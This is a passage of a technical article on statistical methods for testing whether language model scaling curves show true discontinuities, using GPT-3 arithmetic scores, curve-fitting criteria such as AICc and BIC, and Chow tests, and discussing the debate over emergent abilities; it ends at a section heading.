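# Statistical tests for discontinuities in language model scaling curves

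## What a discontinuity is and what a finite set of models can show

A statistical test for a discontinuity assesses whether a quantity changes abruptly at some point or merely changes fast. Here the quantity is a language model's score on a task as models grow. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers often train one design at several sizes, and a plot of the task score against size is called a scaling curve. The vertical axis usually shows accuracy, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. The horizontal axis shows either the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). This axis is normally logarithmic, so equal distances along it multiply the scale by equal factors.

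Many scaling curves climb steadily, but some seem to stay flat and then rise sharply. An early example came from arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a series of eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each model on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 problems of each kind. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions half the time and every other kind less than 10 per cent of the time. The largest model solved 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions.

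Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and argue that nobody could therefore have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They describe scaling curves on which the score stays near random guessing up to a threshold of scale and then rises well above it, and they compare this change to a phase transition, like water freezing.

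This definition concerns presence and absence and doesn't specify the shape of the curve. A score that stays at chance level until a corner in the curve and then climbs slowly satisfies it, and so does a score that jumps. But much of the later literature took emergence to mean a jump. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite a review of around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with the discontinuous appearance of abilities. They object that emergence in complexity science doesn't require an abrupt change, only a new and more compact description of a system. They also report that some of the jumps became gradual improvements when a follow-up study replaced all-or-nothing scores with graded ones, though other researchers have questioned how far that result generalises.

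The choice of horizontal axis matters more between model families than within one. Wei and colleagues plot mostly against training compute and note that plots against parameter count have similar shapes, because most families scaled compute and parameters roughly in proportion. DeepMind's Chinchilla is an exception, with a quarter of the parameters of the earlier Gopher but similar training compute. The two models are 0.6 decades apart on the parameter axis but almost at the same point on the compute axis. Plotted against compute, any difference between their scores would look nearly vertical, even though the training recipe would have caused it. A test for a discontinuity is therefore easiest to interpret within a single family.

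### Jumps, kinks and steep smooth rises

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of scale, and let f(x) be the expected score at that scale, meaning the average over endless training runs and endless test questions. A jump is a place t where the expected score itself changes abruptly:

f(x) = g(x) for x < t, and f(x) = g(x) + d for x ≥ t,

where g is continuous and d, the height of the jump, is not zero. Suppose that g is a constant 5 per cent, d is 40 percentage points and t is 10.5, which corresponds to about 32 billion parameters. A model just below that size then scores 5 per cent on average and a model just above it 45 per cent, however close together the two sizes are.

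At a kink the curve stays connected but its slope changes abruptly:

f(x) = a + m·x + k·max(0, x − t).

At a kink, the slope changes from m before t to m + k after it. For example, if the score is flat at 5 per cent up to 10 billion parameters and then gains 40 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, it is 5.2 per cent at 10.1 billion, 17 per cent at 20 billion and 45 per cent at 100 billion. A "break" is either a jump or a kink, and t is the breakpoint.

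A steep smooth rise has neither. The usual example is the logistic curve, one of the S-shaped curves known as sigmoids:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(x − c))).

Here c is the midpoint, where the score is 50 per cent, and b is the slope per decade. (On a multiple-choice test the curve starts from the chance level instead of zero.) With b = 20 and c = 10.5, the score climbs 76 points between x = 10.4 and x = 10.6, far more than the 40-point jump above. It climbs 10 points between 10.49 and 10.51, and only 1 point between 10.499 and 10.501. The jump is 40 points across all of these intervals, so the two shapes can be distinguished only over narrow intervals.

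Smooth improvement can easily produce a steep rise in a score. Windows on Theory's blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares a language model to an athlete in training. The height she can jump grows steadily, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty over a short stretch of training. The post adds that the rise is sharper when a task takes several successes in a row, as a long calculation does. If a model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the other steps, it gets all k steps right with probability q^k. For ten steps, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the success rate from 0.1 per cent to 35 per cent, and raising q to 0.99 lifts it to 90 per cent. Because q^k is a smooth function of q, this kind of scoring can make a rise very steep but cannot turn a smooth improvement in q into a jump.

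### What the gaps between sizes conceal

Even if every score were exact, the eight GPT-3 models would give only eight points for each task. Straight lines between neighboring points form a continuous curve through all eight, and a polynomial of degree at most seven gives a smooth one. A curve with a jump in any of the seven gaps can also pass through the same points. So no finite set of models can prove that a jump exists or rule one out. Training more models narrows the gaps, but some gap always remains because parameter counts are whole numbers.

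An analyst can show only that a particular family of smooth curves, stated in advance, fails to fit the points, or that the rise is narrower than the gap between two neighbouring model sizes. The second result puts an upper limit on the width of the rise but does not show that the width is zero.

For the logistic curve the width has a simple formula. The score is 10 per cent where exp(−b(x − c)) equals 9, at x = c − ln 9/b. It is 90 per cent where the same exponential equals 1/9, at x = c + ln 9/b. The distance between the two is

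width = 2 ln 9/b = 4.39/b decades.

At a slope of b = 2, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent spans 2.2 decades of scale, a factor of about 157, while at a slope of 20 it spans 0.22 decades, a factor of 1.7. The table applies the formula to the GPT-3 sizes that Brown and colleagues list. Its last column gives the slope at which the rise exactly fills the gap between two models; any steeper rise could fall entirely within that gap.

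| Neighbouring sizes (parameters) | Ratio | Gap in decades | Slope b that fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million to 350 million | 2.8 | 0.45 | 9.8 |
| 350 million to 760 million | 2.2 | 0.34 | 13.0 |
| 760 million to 1.3 billion | 1.7 | 0.23 | 18.8 |
| 1.3 billion to 2.7 billion | 2.1 | 0.32 | 13.8 |
| 2.7 billion to 6.7 billion | 2.5 | 0.39 | 11.1 |
| 6.7 billion to 13 billion | 1.9 | 0.29 | 15.3 |
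| 13 billion to 175 billion | 13.5 | 1.13 | 3.9 |

The last gap matters most because the striking arithmetic results lie across it. It is more than twice as wide as any other, so even a fairly gradual curve can look like a sudden jump. Take a logistic with b = 4 and its midpoint in the middle of the gap, near 48 billion parameters. The 13-billion model would score 9.5 per cent and the 175-billion model 90.5 per cent. If OpenAI had also trained models of 25, 50 and 100 billion parameters, they would have scored about 25, 52 and 78 per cent, and few people would have called the rise abrupt. Plotting against compute does not narrow the gap, because Wei and colleagues put the two models at 2.3 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 training FLOPs, again a factor of about thirteen.

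### Noise in the scores

Real scores also contain error. The model of measurement throughout is

score = f(x) + run noise + item noise.

Run noise is the variation between models of the same size that differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. Item noise arises because a test has finitely many questions. If a model would correctly answer a fraction p of all possible questions of some kind, its score on N independent questions has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N.

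The formula for item noise treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, an idea Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 per cent confidence interval. Brown and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.2 per cent for a language-inference test with 1,500 examples, on which most of their models scored at the chance level of one in three, and the formula gives the same figure. For their arithmetic tasks, which have 2,000 problems each, the standard error is 0.6 points at an accuracy of 8 per cent and 0.9 points at 80 per cent.

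This arithmetic understates the error when questions come in groups, as they often do. A model that misunderstands a passage of text, for example, gets many of the questions about it wrong together. Miller found that on the reading test DROP the true standard error was about three times the simple one, which is equivalent to having a ninth as many questions. However, all the models on a scaling curve usually answer the same questions, so a set that happens to be hard lowers all their scores together. Differences between models are therefore more precise than their separate error bars suggest.

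Run noise is harder to deal with because extra questions do not reduce it. Suppose its standard deviation is 3 points and a model's accuracy is near 50 per cent. The total error is about 3.2 points with 2,000 questions, and would still be 3 with infinitely many. The GPT-3 series has one model at each of eight sizes. If one of them happened to train unusually well, its score would lie above f(x), and it would be impossible to tell from the data whether this was an accident or a bend in the curve.

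### Null hypotheses, false alarms and power

A statistical test starts with a claim that the data can contradict, called the null hypothesis. Statisticians retain it until the data lead them to reject it. To test it, they compute a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. A small p-value means that the data fit the null hypothesis poorly, but it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

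Suppose a model answers 120 of 400 four-option questions correctly. The null hypothesis is that it guesses, with a success rate of 25 per cent. Guessing would produce 120 or more correct answers about 1.3 per cent of the time, so the p-value is about 0.013. If an analyst rejects the null whenever p is below 0.05, they will wrongly reject it for at most one in twenty models that are guessing. Statisticians call this proportion the false alarm rate, or the size of the test.

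Power is how often a test detects a real effect, and it depends on both the size of the effect and the number of questions. If the model's true accuracy is 30 per cent, this test detects the effect about 72 per cent of the time with 400 questions and about 29 per cent with 100. When power is low, a failure to reject the null hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect.

For scaling curves, the null hypothesis is that the curve has no break, which is called the smooth null. A false alarm is a reported break where there is none, and power is the chance of finding a break of a given size. Some false alarms are likely when many tasks are tested. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a test of 200 smooth curves reports ten breaks on average.

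It is easy to mistake a test of whether two models are equally accurate for a test of discontinuity. Every rising curve violates the null hypothesis of equal accuracy, whether the curve is smooth or broken, so rejecting it is not evidence of a break. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose by about 72 points between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Item noise gives that difference a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the data overwhelmingly reject equal accuracy.

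On the same task, the result depends heavily on which smooth null the analyst picks. Krakauer and colleagues give accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 per cent for models of 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. A logistic curve through the upper two points has a slope of about 3.4 logits per decade of parameter count. It takes 1.3 decades to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, which is wider than the gap between the 13 and 175 billion parameter models. The smallest model has exactly 6.7 billion parameters, and the curve predicts an accuracy of 3.2 per cent at that size. The observed score is about 2 points lower, and the standard error from item noise is only 0.4 points, so the logistic does not fit if item noise is the only source of error.

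A different smooth sigmoid, the Gompertz curve f(x) = exp(−exp(−h(x − m))), does fit. It leaves its floor more abruptly than the logistic and approaches its ceiling more slowly. Drawn through the same upper two data points, it predicts 0.9 per cent at 6.7 billion parameters. The logistic's failure is therefore evidence against its symmetrical shape, but not evidence for a jump. The logistic would also fit if run noise were about 2 percentage points. Three data points are too few to favour the Gompertz curve over other candidates.

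### Why a test needs a limit on steepness

More data does not remove the difficulty. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, proved this for regression discontinuity designs, in which economists look for a jump in an average outcome at a known cutoff. One of their examples is a reading score that determines which pupils attend summer school. Their setting allows smooth curves to be arbitrarily steep, so any curve with a jump can be approximated as closely as one likes by smooth curves. No test in a very broad class, which includes the tests in common use, can therefore have power greater than its worst-case false alarm rate. A test that detected some jump 80 per cent of the time would also raise a false alarm at least 80 per cent of the time on some sufficiently steep smooth curve. They prove the same for kinks, since the slope of a smooth curve can change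 over an arbitrarily short stretch.

A discontinuity is harder to test for in a scaling curve than in a study of thousands of pupils, because the analyst seldom knows the breakpoint in advance and has only a handful of model sizes.

The solution Bertanha and Moreira describe is to restrict the curves under consideration. If the smooth null includes only curves that never rise by more than C points per decade, they can no longer imitate a jump, and a test can have real power. For three-digit addition, the rise of 72 points over 1.13 decades averages 64 points per decade. A null with C = 50 allows at most 56 points across the gap, so the data reject it. A null with C = 70 allows 79 points, which is compatible with the data. The result depends on C, which the analyst has to justify from outside the curve being tested. In the summer-school case, Bertanha and Moreira find it reasonable to assume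 that one more point on today's reading test raises the later average by less than one point. A similar ceiling is harder to defend for language models, because a task that requires many correct steps can have a very steep curve with no break in it.

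## Comparing smooth curves with broken ones

If an analyst can't justify a limit on steepness, they can use a narrower test that compares a few specific smooth and broken curves. They fit each curve to the scores and see which fits best after a penalty for extra parameters. The null hypothesis is then that the scores follow a named family of smooth curves, such as logistic curves. The result depends on which curves the analyst includes, how they measure misfit, and how they penalize extra parameters.

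### The candidate curves

In the table, S is scale, for example the number of parameters, and x is its base-10 logarithm. The last column gives each curve's penalty under one criterion, AICc, when there are eight models. The formula appears further down.

| Curve | Expected score | Constants | AICc penalty, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + m·x | 2 | 12 |
| Power law | a + b·S^(−c) | 3 | 21.3 |
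| Logistic, ends fixed at 0 and 100 per cent | 1/(1 + exp(−b(x − c))) | 2 | 12 |
| Logistic with floor L and ceiling U | L + (U − L)/(1 + exp(−b(x − c))) | 4 | 40 |
| Step | L for x < t, U for x ≥ t | 3 | 21.3 |
| Two-segment line | a + m·x + k·max(0, x − t) | 4 | 40 |
| Broken power law, one break | a + b·S^(−c₀)·(1 + (S/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f) | 6 | undefined |

A straight line has no bend and eventually leaves the range from 0 to 100 per cent. A power law bends, but always in the same direction. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that it cannot switch between rising and falling or pass through an inflection point, so it cannot trace an S. The logistic curve can trace an S, and with a free floor and ceiling it need not run from 0 to 100 per cent. The step function is flat on both sides of a single jump. The two-segment line has one kink and can slope on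 both sides of it.

Some of these curves are special or limiting cases of others. A logistic with a free floor and ceiling approaches a step as its slope b grows without limit, so the step can never fit a set of scores better than the best such logistic. At best, it fits about as well with one fewer constant. Similarly, a two-segment line with k = 0 is a straight line.

### Broken power laws

A power law without the constant a is a straight line on a log-log plot. The broken power law of Caballero and colleagues joins several such lines with smooth bends. They took the idea from astrophysics, where similar formulas are common. In the table's formula, d is the position of the break, c₁ is the change in slope there, and f controls how sharp the bend is. Each further break adds another bracketed factor with its own c, d and f, so a curve with n breaks has 3 + 3n constants.

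The role of f is clearest in the local slope. With a set aside, the slope on the double-logarithmic plot is −c₀ − c₁·w, where

w = 1/(1 + (d/S)^(1/f)).

The weight w follows a logistic curve along the scale axis, rising from 0 well below the break to 1 well above it. It goes from 10 to 90 per cent over 1.91·f decades, so the bend spreads over almost two decades when f = 1 and 0.19 decades when f = 0.1. The latter is narrower than the smallest gap between two GPT-3 sizes. As f approaches zero, the bend becomes a kink, but the curve stays continuous because the two power laws still meet at d. It can look almost vertical if c₁ is also very large.

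Caballero and colleagues use the word "break" for a bend of any sharpness. They define emergence and phase transitions as scaling behaviour with at least one break, which covers nearly every plot in their paper, so a fitted break is not evidence of an abrupt change. How abrupt a break is depends on the parameter f, and a handful of models is seldom enough to estimate f well.

They also note that, with enough segments, their formula can fit any smooth curve of one variable. A close fit by a broken power law is therefore unsurprising and is weak evidence on its own, so they base their argument on extrapolation.

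### Measuring the misfit

Analysts usually fit a curve by least squares. A model's residual is its observed score minus the score on the curve, and the analyst chooses the curve's constants to minimize the sum of the squared residuals, called the residual sum of squares (RSS). If the errors are normally distributed with the same variance at every model size, these constants also give the observed scores the highest probability.

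Test scores do not have equal variances. With 2,000 questions, item noise has a standard error of 0.3 points at an accuracy of 2 per cent and 1.1 points at 50 per cent. The binomial likelihood takes this into account. If a model gets a share y of N questions right and the curve gives it f, the model contributes

N·[y·ln f + (1 − y)·ln(1 − f)]

to the log-likelihood, and the analyst maximises the total. A miss of 4 points now counts for much more near zero than in the middle of the range. A curve that gives a model practically no chance of a correct answer fits terribly if the model gets 80 of 2,000 questions right.

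The binomial likelihood accounts for error from the questions but not for run noise, so with thousands of questions it can reject every simple curve on the list. Least squares estimates the noise from the residuals, so a badly shaped curve leads to a large noise estimate rather than a rejection. An analyst can combine the two by letting the variance exceed the binomial value, which adds another constant to fit.

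### Paying for extra constants

A curve with more constants fits at least as well as any simpler curve it contains, even when the extra constants only follow the noise. The corrected Akaike information criterion, AICc, adds a penalty for them. For least squares it is, up to a term that is the same for all curves,

AICc = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1).

Here n is the number of models and K is the number of constants plus one, because the noise variance also has to be estimated. The criterion estimates how badly the fitted curve would predict a fresh set of scores at the same sizes. Only differences in the criterion between curves matter, and the curve with the lowest value is the best. The last term corrects for small samples and is close to zero when n is large.

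The small-sample correction in AICc has a large effect when a scaling curve contains only eight language models. The two penalty terms add up to 2Kn/(n − K − 1), where n is the number of language models and K is the number of fitted parameters, including the error variance. With n = 8, the penalty is 12 for a straight line (K = 3), 21.3 for a step (K = 4) and 40 for a two-segment line (K = 5). A two-segment line must therefore reduce the RSS of a straight line by a factor of 33 before its AICc is lower. With 20 language models, a factor of 1.4 is enough. A broken power law with one break has K = 7, so its AICc is undefined for eight language models because n − K − 1 is zero.

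The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, replaces both penalty terms with K·ln n. It is based on an approximation of how probable the data are under each family, averaged over all values of the family's constants. With eight models the penalty is 6.2 for a line, 8.3 for a step and 10.4 for a two-segment line. BIC is usually stricter than AICc because ln n exceeds 2 from eight models upward, but for very small samples the correction in AICc makes AICc stricter. Both formulas count the breakpoint t as one ordinary constant, which understates the freedom it gives. A step fits equally well wherever t lies within a gap between two models, and the analyst has in effect tried every gap. Tests for a break at an unknown place account for this search directly.

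Held-out prediction compares curves without counting their constants. The analyst fits each curve to the scores of some of the models, usually the smaller ones, and compares its predictions with the scores of the rest. A curve that has fit the noise tends to predict those scores poorly. However, this method leaves fewer models for the fit, and with a series as short as GPT-3's, the result may depend on one held-out score.

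### Eight scores for two-digit addition

The appendix of the GPT-3 paper (Brown et al.) lists the scores of all eight models on two-digit addition with 50 solved examples in the prompt. As a worked example, the table shows these scores and the residuals, in percentage points, of four curves fitted to them by least squares.

| Parameters | Score | Line | Step | Logistic, ends 0 and 100 | Logistic, free floor |
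|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | +19.9 | −3.8 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | +7.8 | −1.7 | +4.1 | −0.4 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | −3.6 | −2.3 | +3.5 | −1.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | −10.0 | −1.3 | +4.4 | 0.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | −15.7 | +3.1 | +8.0 | +4.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | −25.3 | +6.1 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | +9.2 | −22.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | +17.7 | +22.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

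The best-fitting step function rises from 5.8 to 77.8 per cent between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. The logistic with fixed ends has a slope of about 7.2 per tenfold increase in parameters and a midpoint near 12 billion parameters. Fitting the floor as well gives a floor of 4.5 per cent and raises the slope to about 9. The next table gives the criteria and the score that each curve predicts for the largest model when fitted only to the other seven.

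| Curve | Constants | RSS | AICc | BIC | Prediction for 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, free floor | 3 | 25 | 30.4 | 17.4 | 100 |
| Logistic, ends 0 and 100 | 2 | 119 | 33.6 | 27.8 | 100 |
| Straight line | 2 | 1,851 | 55.6 | 49.8 | 54 |
| Step | 3 | 1,061 | 60.4 | 47.4 | 56 |
| Two-segment line | 4 | about 400 | 71.3 | 41.7 | 227 |

The logistic fits better than the step because of the 13-billion-parameter model, which scores 55.5 per cent. The step must group that model with either the small models or the largest one. It is off by 22 points on each of the top two scores, and those two errors account for 990 of its RSS of 1,061. The choice of penalty does not affect this result, because the logistic with a free floor has as many constants as the step and an RSS about forty times smaller.

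The result therefore also depends on one model. Without the 13-billion-parameter model, the step fits slightly better, with an RSS of 71 against about 81 for the logistic with fixed ends. The logistic would still have the lower AICc, at 31 against 44, but only because AICc heavily penalizes the step's extra constant when there are just seven data points.

The 13-billion-parameter model's score also changes with the prompt. Brown and colleagues report 73.0 per cent when the prompt contains one solved example instead of 50. The difference of 17.5 points is many times the item noise. The logistic with fixed ends still fits the one-example scores better than the step does, with an RSS of about 150 against 630, so changing the prompt alters the curve but not the ranking of the two fits.

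The comparison rules out only a curve that is flat on both sides of one jump. Eight scores are too few to test for a jump on top of a slope, because two separate straight lines with a jump between them have five constants, and the AICc penalty for that curve with eight models is 96. The scores also do not clearly favour the logistic over every other smooth curve. A Gompertz curve, which is an asymmetrical sigmoid, has an AICc of 34.5 with its ends at 0 and 100, against 33.6 for the corresponding logistic.

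Among the curves that fit badly, AICc ranks the line first, the step second and the two-segment line third, while BIC ranks them in the reverse order. A researcher who compared only the line and the two-segment line on these eight numbers would report a break using BIC (41.7 for the two-segment line against 49.8 for the line) but not using AICc (71.3 against 55.6). Neither comparison would include the curve that fits the data best.

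The binomial likelihood also ranks the logistic above the step, but it gives a different fitted curve. It measures misfit by the deviance, which would be about 5 or 6 here if item noise were the only error. With 2,000 questions per model, the deviance is about 1,740 for the step and about 750 for the logistic with fixed ends. The logistic's slope falls from 7.2 to 3.0, because a steep curve with a floor of zero would assign almost no probability to the few correct answers the smallest models gave. Letting the floor vary raises the slope to about 8 and reduces the deviance to about 105. That is still about twenty times the value expected from item noise alone, so either run noise is considerable or the curve's shape is not quite right.

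In the last column of the table, the two-segment line extends the steep climb between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters and predicts an accuracy of 227 per cent. Both logistic curves predict the largest model's score almost perfectly, partly because the analyst had fixed their ceiling at 100 per cent beforehand. The scores of the seven smaller models would not be enough to estimate the ceiling from the data.

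### How the metric sets the null

All these fits use exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer as right only if every part of it is right. A model that gets each of an answer's k tokens (words or pieces of words) right with independent probability p scores p^k. With k = 5, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from 0.03 to 0.59. A straight line may therefore be a reasonable null model for p but a very poor one for p^5.

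A little more algebra suggests what the smooth null for exact match should look like. Assume that −ln p, the average log loss per token if p is the same throughout, falls with scale as a power law, A·S^(−α). Then

p^k = exp(−kA·S^(−α)),

which is a Gompertz curve in x, with slope α·ln 10 per decade. The length of the answer changes only the position of the curve. Going from one token to five moves it to the right by 0.7/α decades. Its width from 10 to 90 per cent is 1.34/α decades whatever k is. Under this assumption, strict scoring explains why a rise starts late, but the rise is narrow only if the loss on the task itself falls quickly. For two-digit addition it would have to fall by a factor of 3.6 between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, while the model barely doubles in size.

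The same conversion works in reverse. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, the cube root of each score would be the accuracy per digit: 27, 34, 33, 36, 45, 49, 82 and 100 per cent. This curve is much gentler at the bottom, and the RSS of a straight line drops from 1,851 to 588. But the largest rise between neighbouring sizes is still from 6.7 to 13 billion, at 33 points. The assumptions are also crude, since some answers have only two digits and one wrong carry can make several digits wrong. The AICc values of the two versions are not comparable, because AICc is only valid for comparing curves fitted to the same numbers.

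In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo held a model's outputs fixed and changed only the scoring. According to the abstract, as quoted in *Emergence* (2025), alleged emergent abilities "evaporate with different metrics or with better statistics". The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) covers the dispute that followed.

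They first re-examined GPT-3's arithmetic. When they replaced exact match with token edit distance (the number of tokens that must be changed, inserted or deleted to correct an answer), the sharp rises became gradual improvements. They also used more questions, which is what "better statistics" refers to. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of scoring exactly zero on 100 questions, so a short test can make a slow rise look flat.

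A second test covered the many tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark. The apparent jumps occurred mostly under a few all-or-nothing metrics, and for Google's LaMDA models they faded when a graded score replaced the share of correct choices. A third test produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, simply through the choice of a suitably harsh metric.

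These tests show that a sharp rise in a harsh metric is weak evidence of a sharp change in anything else. They do not rule out jumps with scale in graded scores, which can take any value between two limits, so curve fitting is still needed to check for them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, accepts that metric choice explains some reported discontinuities, but cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples, and in internal representations during individual training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous discontinuities in several continuous measures, including word length and the distance between probability distributions. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) relays the argument that some abilities appear once pre-training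 loss falls below a threshold, under both continuous and discontinuous metrics.

Much of this evidence plots performance against training steps rather than model size. A sudden change during one training run is compatible with a smooth curve across model sizes, because runs of different sizes may change at different steps and their final scores may still line up smoothly. The survey of emergent abilities also notes that the scores of models trained with different seeds can fall into two clusters, one for models that have acquired a skill and one for models that have not. The average score can then rise smoothly with scale as more models join the upper cluster, even though hardly any model scores near the average. With one run per size, the curve for such a task would jump up or down almost at random, and neither a step nor a logistic with evenly spread noise would describe it properly.

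### Choosing by prediction

Caballero and colleagues ran a large comparison of how well the broken power law and four earlier formulas extrapolate. The earlier formulas were a pure power law, a power law with a constant, and two that also allow for a plateau at the level of random guessing. They used an existing benchmark of scaling data in which the horizontal axis is the amount of training data. They fitted each formula to results from the smaller data sets and used it to predict results at larger ones. They measured error as the root mean square difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed values.

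The broken power law had the lowest error on 69 per cent of 72 image tasks, compared with 14 per cent for the next best formula. On 20 language tasks, the figures were 75 and 10 per cent. But on a unit-conversion task with one example in the prompt, this more flexible curve had the largest error of all five formulas, about seven times that of the best. Its bends can also be gentle, so good predictions are evidence of a bend but not of an abrupt one.

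To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest holding out data a second time. The analyst sets aside the few points at the largest scales from the data intended for fitting, fits curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keeps the number that predicts the set-aside points best. The analyst then tests the chosen curve on the data reserved for the final comparison. This procedure needs a fairly long series. Caballero and colleagues also fitted GPT-3 scores at seven model sizes and predicted the eighth, but a curve with one break has six constants, only one fewer than the number of points fitted. They report good extrapolations on some tasks and say that many others would need considerably more than seven points, because scores vary more between seeds when the horizontal axis is model size.

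Held-out prediction can judge a sharp break only when the data used for fitting reach it. If the break lies among the held-out points, every curve fitted below it will miss, including one with the correct functional form. "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" tested this limit by training small models on four-digit addition with data sets of 144 to 1,008 examples, averaging more than 1,000 seeds at each size. The fitted curve had a sharp break at about 415 examples, but accurate extrapolation required points up to at least 720. In a simulation with no noise, it still required points up to 415.

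Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies similar methods to progress over time, fitting eight curves to four measures of AI capability against release date instead of scale. Six of the curves are smooth: a straight line, quadratic, power-law, exponential and hyperbolic growth, and a line whose trend grows logarithmically. The other two allow a break. One is a piecewise line, for which BIC is used to decide whether to include a breakpoint. The other fits separate lines to reasoning models (which produce intermediate steps before they answer) and to all other models.

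Epoch AI judges the curves by expanding-window validation. It fits each curve to at least the first four or five data points, predicts the later ones, then adds one data point and repeats. The main measure is the error over the following six months. It then drops data points one at a time, or in blocks for daily data, to see how easily the ranking changes. A curve counts as one of the best if it overtakes the leader in at least 5 per cent of these variations. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

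The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures, with a one-off rise for reasoning models and a trend two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the evidence for acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for a break. The type of model determines which line applies, so the breakpoint t doesn't have to be estimated from the scores, as it usually does for scaling curves. On the fourth measure, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, a single line predicted best. Epoch AI notes that it had only about a year of data on this benchmark from before reasoning models, which leaves little power to detect a break.

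### Line, sigmoid and step inside a network

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) takes an idea from neuroscience, that information becomes available to the whole brain all at once, and tests it on twelve language models. It measures how accurately a simple classifier can read off a linguistic property from the activity of each layer in a network. It then uses AICc to compare a line, a four-constant sigmoid and a step as descriptions of how that accuracy changes with layer depth. A large sigmoid slope indicates an abrupt transition between layers.

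If the step does not improve on the sigmoid's AICc by at least 4, Rahbar reports that the data are consistent with both a graded transition and a true step. A gap of 4 corresponds to a relative weight of about seven to one, so it is reasonable to treat anything less as undecided. This caution also suits the data, because 116 of the 504 fitted sigmoids (23 per cent) reached the maximum slope that Rahbar allowed. Some of these transitions happened between two neighbouring layers, where the data cannot determine a slope. Many others came from heavily corrupted inputs, on which the classifiers performed near chance and the vertical sigmoid was fitting noise. To check for this, Rahbar shuffled the labels, which removes any real transition, and the average slope fell from 113 to 12.

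The threshold of 4 is harder for the step to reach in deeper networks, however. Because the step is a limiting case of the sigmoid, it can never have the smaller RSS, so its largest possible advantage is the difference between the two penalties. For a network with 24 layers, measured at 25 depths, that difference is 13.2 − 10 = 3.2. The step therefore can't reach the threshold, however abrupt the transition, and the same is true for any series of 18 or more points. Ten of the twelve models have at least 24 layers, so the step can't reach the threshold for any of them. For the smallest model, with six layers and seven points, the difference is 70 − 28 = 42, so the step would pass the threshold even if the sigmoid fitted considerably better.

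## Testing whether there is a break at all

AICc and BIC rank curves without controlling how often an analyst will report a break in a curve that has none. A significance test controls this false alarm rate, provided the analyst compares the test statistic with the right distribution. That distribution is well known if the analyst chose the breakpoint before seeing the scores, but almost everyone who studies scaling curves searches for the breakpoint, which makes the distribution quite different.

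### A break at a place fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test for a known breakpoint in 1960. The analyst fits one line to all the models and then two separate lines, one to the models below the breakpoint and one to those above it. Let RSS₀ be the residual sum of squares of the single line and RSS₁ that of the two lines together. The statistic is

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁)/q] / [RSS₁/(n − 2q)],

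where n is the number of models and q the number of constants per line, here 2. The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra constant, and the denominator estimates the noise. If the single line is correct and the errors are normal with equal variance, F follows the F distribution with q and n − 2q degrees of freedom. With eight models that means 2 and 4, and the 5 per cent cutoff is 6.94. Because the two lines need not meet, the test responds to a jump, to a change of slope, or to both.

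Eight models can be split in five places if each side must have at least two. The table gives the Chow test at each split for GPT-3's scores on two-digit addition, the example from the previous section. A single line fitted to all eight models has an RSS of 1,851.

| Split between | RSS of the two lines | F | Ordinary p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 and 760 million | 762 | 2.9 | 0.17 |
| 760 million and 1.3 billion | 548 | 4.8 | 0.09 |
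| 1.3 and 2.7 billion | 416 | 6.9 | 0.051 |
| 2.7 and 6.7 billion | 401 | 7.2 | 0.047 |
| 6.7 and 13 billion | 11 | 326 | 0.00004 |

Each p-value is correct only if the analyst chose that split beforehand, for instance because an earlier model family had changed at that size or the developer had altered the training recipe there. An analyst who picks the split after looking at the plot has already compared all five splits by eye.

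### What the search does to the p-value

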